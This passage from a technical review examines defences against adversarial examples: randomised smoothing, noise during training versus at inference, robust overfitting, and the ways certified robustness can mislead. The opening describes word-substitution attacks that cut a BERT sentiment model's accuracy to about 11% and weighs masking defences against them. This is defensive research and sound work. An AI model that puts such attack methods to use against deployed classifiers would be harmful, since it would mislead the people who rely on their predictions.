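The tests used IMDb film reviews and three word-replacement attacks. A standard BERT model averaged 11.3% accuracy under attack. With noise but no masking the average was 50.1%, and with masking it was 65.1%. Clean accuracy did not fall. Masking helped much more against two of the attacks than against the third, where accuracy rose only from 57.0% to 58.7%. The attacks searched by querying the model and were not designed around this defence, so random answers may have disrupted the search. Training also shifted the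 embeddings along the gradient of the loss, which makes it harder to say how much of the gain came from the noise.

The cell argument applies fully to text because it does not depend on a distance between inputs. If preprocessing replaced every word with a fixed representative of its synonym set, no swap within a set could change the prediction. But words do not form separate clusters, which is the same difficulty Chen and colleagues found with colours. "Sharp" can mean "clever" or "pointed", so putting all its synonyms in one set would merge words with unrelated meanings. Moon and colleagues' masking does not guarantee that synonym swaps leave the prediction unchanged, because the words it masks depend on the sentence, and changing one word can change that selection.

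Smoothing carries over to text in a modified form. A Gaussian certificate for the embeddings covers a Euclidean distance, so it protects against a synonym only if the synonym's embedding is close enough to the original word's. Random masking gives a guarantee in terms of words. Suppose a system masks each word independently with probability 0.9 and takes a vote over many masked copies. If an attacker replaces one word, that word is masked in 90% of copies, so no class's vote share can move by more than 0.1. With two replaced words, the limit is 0.19. In a two-class problem, a class with 70% of the votes would survive any two replacements, provided the model can still classify a sentence with 90% of its words masked.

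## Where the noise must act, and which accuracy counts

Two disagreements about whether these defences count as regularisation can be at least partly tested. The first is whether the protection comes from the learned weights or from the noise at inference. The second is whether accuracy on attacked inputs counts as generalisation. This second question depends partly on definitions, but evidence about overfitting and clean accuracy affects how reasonable each definition is.

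### Dziedzic and Krishnan's comparison of defences

In *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020) accept that perturbing inputs and features during training is equivalent to a form of Lipschitz regularisation. But they deny that the defences they tested are standard regularisation, because these also add noise at inference. They write that training with the noise is valuable, but "we do not believe that this is fully a regularization effect". They also exclude feature squeezing, because it is non-differentiable.

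In their first experiments, they perturbed images only at inference. They attacked trained networks without accounting for any defence, which reduced accuracy to 0%, and then perturbed the attacked images. Their methods included random noise, reduced colour depth and frequency compression, which discards fine detail. At the best strength, accuracy recovered to about 85% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet, and the size of the perturbation mattered much more than its type. They attribute the recovery to the instability of adversarial images. The largest second derivatives were about ten times greater around these images than around the originals, so a small random change often restored the correct class.

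The recovery depended on a weak attack. In another test on CIFAR-10, the attacker took a single adaptive step, assuming that the defence was Laplace noise. This noise produces large values more often than Gaussian noise. The resulting images also fooled other defences. Accuracy was 3% with frequency compression, 24% with Gaussian noise, 39% with uniform noise and 47% with Laplace noise. The paper's text gives about 24% as the maximum for the random defences, which does not match its table. An attacker with more steps could bring accuracy to zero.

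The main adaptive test used a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10 and a Carlini/Wagner attack. Frequency compression, applied only at inference, preserved up to 50% accuracy when the attacker ignored it, but accuracy fell to 0% when the attacker computed gradients through it. RobustNet, a network that adds Gaussian noise before every convolutional layer in both training and inference, was much more robust. Dziedzic and Krishnan concluded that perturbation defences offer "almost no robustness to adaptive attacks unless these perturbations are observed during training". The first version of the paper, *An Empirical Evaluation of Perturbation-based Defenses* (2020), made this claim only about defences that perturb the input.

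The comparison does not isolate the effect of training, because RobustNet, unlike frequency compression, is also random and acts on every layer. A third network in the same test compressed the signals in every layer during training and inference, but without randomness. Gradient attacks still defeated it, so training with a perturbation was not enough to stop them.

Some of RobustNet's apparent strength may also come from weak attacks. Averaging the gradient over ten noise draws lowered its accuracy by about 10% compared with an ordinary attack, although further draws added little. An attack that uses only the model's outputs failed because the outputs kept changing. Dziedzic and Krishnan infer that RobustNet obscures its gradients by randomising them.

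RobustNet's design comes from *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (2017), which claims that its noisy training is equivalent to regularising the Lipschitz constant. The derivation yields only a term proportional to the trace of the Hessian, so it does not establish that equivalence. Other arguments that training noise regularises the Lipschitz constant have the same gap.

Adding noise both before the first layer and in the inner layers gave more robustness than adding it in either place alone. This fits the finding by Camuto and colleagues that noise in all layers shrinks the input Jacobian more than input noise alone. But each of the networks compared for robustness also had noise at inference, so the shrinkage may not be the cause of the extra robustness.

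Dziedzic and Krishnan compared adding noise only at inference with adding it during both training and inference. They perturbed the network's weights instead of its inputs. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 hardly affected clean accuracy and gave no extra robustness. At 0.02, noise at inference alone reduced accuracy to chance, while training with the same noise restored clean accuracy. At 0.07, a network trained with the noise was more robust but less accurate on clean images.

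This experiment shows that a network must learn to function under strong noise. It is much weaker evidence about where the protection comes from, because the network with noise only at inference had no accuracy left for an attack to reduce. The experiment also lacked the most informative condition, a network trained with noise and then attacked with the noise turned off.

The result seems to conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that training on a random transformation makes attacks more successful, mostly because the two use different measures. Attacks that try to force a chosen answer rarely succeed against a network that answers at random, but that network's robust accuracy cannot exceed about 10%. Training can therefore raise both the attack's success rate and robust accuracy.

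### Training noise in a smoothed classifier

Certified accuracy gives a cleaner test, because it does not depend on the strength of an attack. Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, applied randomised smoothing to base classifiers trained with and without Gaussian noise. They also tried putting a denoiser, a separate network trained to remove Gaussian noise, in front of an ordinary classifier whose weights stayed frozen. Certified accuracy at several radii was as follows:

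| Base classifier | ImageNet, radius 0.5 | ImageNet, radius 1.0 | CIFAR-10, radius 0.25 | CIFAR-10, radius 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained with noise | 52% | 39% | 59% | 45% |
| Trained without noise | 4% | 0% | 7% | 3% |
| Trained without noise, plus denoiser | 33% | 14% | 56% | 41% |
| The same, but with a denoiser trained on substitute classifiers | 31% | 12% | 45% | 20% |

Omitting the training noise removed nearly all the certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.25, the smoothed classifier trained without noise had a clean accuracy of 10%, the same as guessing. Averaging still limited the function's slope, but it did not produce a useful margin between classes.

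Some part of the system has to learn about the noise, but the denoiser results suggest that it can be a separate network, so the protection need not be in the classifier's weights. The best denoisers on CIFAR-10 were trained so that the classifier would give a noisy image, once denoised, the same class as the clean original. They were not trained to remove an attacker's changes. The denoiser and classifier together still count as a model trained with noise, even though the classifier never changed.

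Some evidence also suggests that a constraint at inference leaves the weights more freedom. Cohen and colleagues compared smoothing with a method by Wong and colleagues, which trains a network to be certifiable without noise at inference. With the same small residual network, smoothing certified more images at all but the smallest radii. Cohen and colleagues attribute the difference to excessive regularisation in the other method, which often drives many weights to exactly zero. The comparison slightly favours smoothing because its guarantees hold only with high probability, while those of Wong and colleagues are certain.

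### Noise in training only

*Faults That Fortify* (Omidi, Tahmasivand and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing noise in training alone. They lowered the voltage of a graphics processor while it trained image classifiers, which causes occasional arithmetic errors, mostly in the least significant digits. They returned the processor to normal voltage for testing, so the finished networks were deterministic and any protection had to be in the weights.

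The study covered three networks, LeNet, VGG-6 and MobileNetV3, and used the MNIST and CIFAR-10 datasets. Each network went through ordinary and adversarial training, at normal and reduced voltage, with matched random seeds and settings. Under a 100-step gradient attack at increasing strengths, the networks trained at reduced voltage were more accurate in every comparison, including after adversarial training, though the gain was smaller for MobileNetV3. Reducing the voltage cut power use by 34% to 39%.

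The design is good because a deterministic network gives an attacker stable gradients. The evaluation is weaker because it used one kind of attack, presented the robustness results only as curves, and reported no repeated runs. Matching the seeds does not replace repeated runs, since tiny arithmetic differences can make two training runs diverge, much as a new seed would. Three networks under two kinds of training give at least six comparisons. If each comparison were a fair coin toss, six would all favour the reduced voltage only once in 64 trials. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the direction of the result, but the size of the gain is uncertain. Omidi and colleagues call their results preliminary.

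They describe the faults as implicit regularisation that may work by favouring flatter solutions, but they did not measure flatness or the Jacobian. Bishop's derivation does not directly apply, because the errors affect every calculation in training, including the gradients and weight updates, and are not noise added to the inputs. In Luo's thesis, noise added to gradients had a negligible effect on the Lipschitz constant. The study therefore supports the claim that training noise can leave protection in the weights, but not any particular explanation of how.

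### Smoothing a predictor of vehicle paths

*Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) also compared noise at inference alone with noise at both stages, using models that predict where a vehicle will go from its recent path. An attacker drives slightly differently to mislead the model. The defence averages the predictions for 20 noisy copies of the path, with noise added either to the positions or to the controls, such as acceleration.

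The table gives the average prediction error in metres for two models, Trajectron++ and ADAPT, on recordings from German roundabouts. The noise level is 0.25 metres. Each cell lists the error without an attack, then the error when the attacker may deviate by up to 1 metre.

| Model and noise | No smoothing | Noise at inference only | Noise in training and at inference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trajectron++, positions | 0.116, 6.335 | 0.341, 2.708 | 0.300, 1.724 |
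| Trajectron++, controls | 0.116, 6.335 | 0.533, 4.880 | 0.376, 1.104 |
| ADAPT, positions | 0.537, 0.747 | 1.504, 1.644 | 1.174, 1.206 |
| ADAPT, controls | 0.537, 0.747 | 0.494, 0.569 | 0.647, 0.685 |

Noise at inference alone reduced the error under attack in three of the four cases. Adding noise in training reduced it further for Trajectron++, by a large amount when the noise was in the controls. For ADAPT, adding noise in training helped when the noise was in the positions but made the defence less effective when it was in the controls. With position noise, ADAPT did worse under attack than with no defence.

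Without an attack, smoothing slightly reduced ADAPT's error, from 0.537 to 0.494 metres. Schumann and colleagues, citing Bishop, take this to support the idea that smoothing regularises the model against overfitting. But Bishop's theorem concerns noise in training, while this improvement came from noise at inference only. Adding noise in training as well raised the error to 0.647 metres. The improvement fits better with the argument that averaging replaces a jagged function with a smoother one.

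The attack had access to the model's gradients, but Schumann and colleagues do not state whether it accounted for the smoothing. Some results suggest that stronger attacks were possible. On a second dataset, from a driving simulator, ADAPT with control noise had an error of 1.558 metres when the attacker could deviate by 0.5 metres, but 1.428 metres when the limit was 1 metre. A larger limit should never make the best attack less harmful. Schumann and colleagues also computed no certificates. The usual slope limit for smoothing assumes scores between 0 and 1, and predicted positions are not confined to that range.

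### Whether robust accuracy counts as generalisation

The second disagreement matters because many of these defences reduce clean accuracy. In Dziedzic and Krishnan's tests on CIFAR-10, an undefended network classified 93.6% of clean images correctly. Rounding to 4 bits lowered this to 91.9%, and rounding to 2 bits lowered it to 87.4%. Uniform noise of up to 0.03 per pixel value reduced accuracy by about one point, and noise of up to 0.1 reduced it by 23 points. Frequency compression at 50% gave 91.6%, or 92.3% if the network was also trained with compression. If only clean accuracy counts, none of these changes improved generalisation.

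If attacked inputs count too, the answer depends on how common and how effective attacks are. Frequency compression lowered clean accuracy by roughly 2 points and raised accuracy under attack by roughly 50 when the attacker ignored the defence. With those figures, the defence improves overall accuracy if more than about 4% of inputs (2 in 52) are attacked. The adaptive attacker reduced accuracy to 0%, so against that attacker the defence only lowers clean accuracy, however common attacks are.

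There is a good formal argument for counting attacked inputs. For a loss $\ell$ and a limit $\varepsilon$ on the attacker, the expected robust loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,t)}\Big[\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(f(x+\delta),\, t\big)\Big].$$

This is an average over new examples, like ordinary generalisation error, but it uses the worst loss near each input instead of the loss at the input. When $\varepsilon = 0$, it equals the ordinary expected loss. A model can also overfit by this measure, doing well on its training examples and badly on new ones.

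Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that this happens routinely. Training a large network for as long as possible often does little harm to test accuracy in ordinary deep learning, but they found that overfitting during adversarial training greatly reduced robust accuracy on new images. The effect, known as robust overfitting, appeared on SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, both for attacks limited by Euclidean distance and for attacks limited by the change to each pixel value.

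Rice and colleagues then tried standard remedies, including regularisation and data augmentation. None on its own did significantly better than early stopping, which ends training before test performance gets worse. Early stopping is itself a common form of regularisation, so regularisation may still be useful here. But the result shows that a technique's success on clean data is a poor guide to its effect on robust accuracy. Rebuffi and colleagues reported in 2021 that augmentation does help when combined with averaging the network's weights over the course of training.

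Theory suggests that robust overfitting is not inevitable. In *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove that some large networks can fit the adversarial training data almost perfectly and still have good robust accuracy on new data. The proof requires well-separated classes, good data and a suitable limit on the attacker, and it does not show that training will find such networks. The researchers also conclude that some gap between robust performance on training data and on new data is unavoidable.

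Given these results, it is reasonable to speak of robust generalisation, but people can still keep the narrower usage. The drawback of the wider usage is that whether a defence counts as regularisation then depends on the chosen loss. The same defence can be a regulariser under one limit on the attacker but not under a different limit or on clean inputs.

### When a robust prediction is wrong

The formula for robust loss keeps the label $t$ fixed while the input changes. This is a mistake if the permitted change can alter the input's true class. Suppose the true class changes at $x = 0.5$, a test input lies at 0.3, and the attacker may move it by up to 0.3. A classifier with its boundary at 0.5 classifies every input correctly, yet it counts as not robust because the attacker can reach 0.6. Moving the boundary to 0.65 makes the classifier count as robust, although it then misclassifies every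 input between 0.5 and 0.65.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) showed that published defences make this kind of error. The researchers altered MNIST digits so that people would see a different digit while robust models' predictions stayed the same. Their automatic method found the most similar training image of another class, after small shifts and rotations, and moved the original towards it. They also edited 50 digits by hand and asked 40 people to label samples of the results.

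With changes of up to 0.4 per pixel, at least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit for 37% of the automatic examples and 88% of the handmade ones. At the usual limit of 0.3, the figures were 21% and 26%, so even that limit allows changes that turn one digit into another.

One of the tested models was proven to keep the original, correct label on at least 87% of test images under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. It kept the original label on 96% of the automatic examples but agreed with the human labels on only 63%. On the handmade examples, it agreed with the human labels 12% of the time. The proof was valid, but it covered many images whose correct label had changed.

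An undefended network did better on this test than the robust ones. On the automatic examples at 0.4 where people saw a new digit, it agreed with them 51% of the time, compared with 8% for one of the defended models. Tramèr and colleagues found that adversarial training against larger changes made networks worse at noticing real changes of class. Augmenting the training data with small rotations and shifts partly corrected this, but networks trained against large changes still did worse than the undefended one. Neither clean accuracy nor the usual robust accuracy would have revealed the problem.

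The experiments used only MNIST, because it was the only image dataset on which models had become robust to large changes. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that CIFAR-10 models trained against changes of 32/255 have the same fault, but the more usual limit of 8/255 is much smaller. In their ImageNet example, a change of Euclidean length 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results cover radii only up to 3, although replacing a smaller object would take a shorter change. Robust accuracy is therefore a sensible measure of generalisation if the limit is too small for a change to alter the true class, but misleading otherwise.

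### An experiment that would separate the accounts

None of these studies used the same noise in training only, at inference only and at both stages. Dziedzic and Krishnan, the denoising study and Schumann and colleagues all lacked a network trained with noise and tested without it, while Omidi and colleagues tested no noise at inference. A direct experiment would train the same network with and without Gaussian input noise, then test each version with the noise off and with a vote over many noisy copies. The two accounts predict different results:

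| Where the noise acts | If the weights provide the protection | If averaging at inference provides it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training only | Smaller slopes and most of the gain in robust accuracy | Little gain in robust accuracy |
| Inference only | Little gain | A clear gain, if the network can still classify noisy images |
| Both | Little more than training alone | Much more than training alone |

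The experiment would need to record clean accuracy, robust accuracy and an estimate of the local Lipschitz constant. One could estimate the constant by searching around each test image for the steepest change in the scores. The search should use the function that makes the predictions, which is the averaged one when there is noise at inference. Dividing the winning class's lead by the slope would prevent a rescaling of the scores from looking like a change in robustness. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020) offers a small precedent, reporting a proven Lipschitz bound for one network and accuracy under random noise for another. However, it used MNIST images reduced to 14 by 14 pixels, and its method was much slower at full size.

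The noise levels should start low enough that the network trained without noise remains usable. Otherwise the inference-only condition would again test a network whose predictions are no better than guesses. The attacks should average gradients over many draws, take many steps and stay within limits that leave the true class unchanged. Repeating the experiment with several random seeds would show how much of any difference is due to chance.

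Training another group of networks with an explicit Jacobian penalty instead of noise would test the mechanism. If they matched the networks trained with noise on all three measures, the penalty would explain the protection left in the weights. The results could also be mixed. If robust accuracy were 0% with no noise, 30% with training noise, 5% with inference noise and 50% with both, training would account for 30 points, and averaging would add 20 more to a network trained with noise but only 5 to one trained without it.
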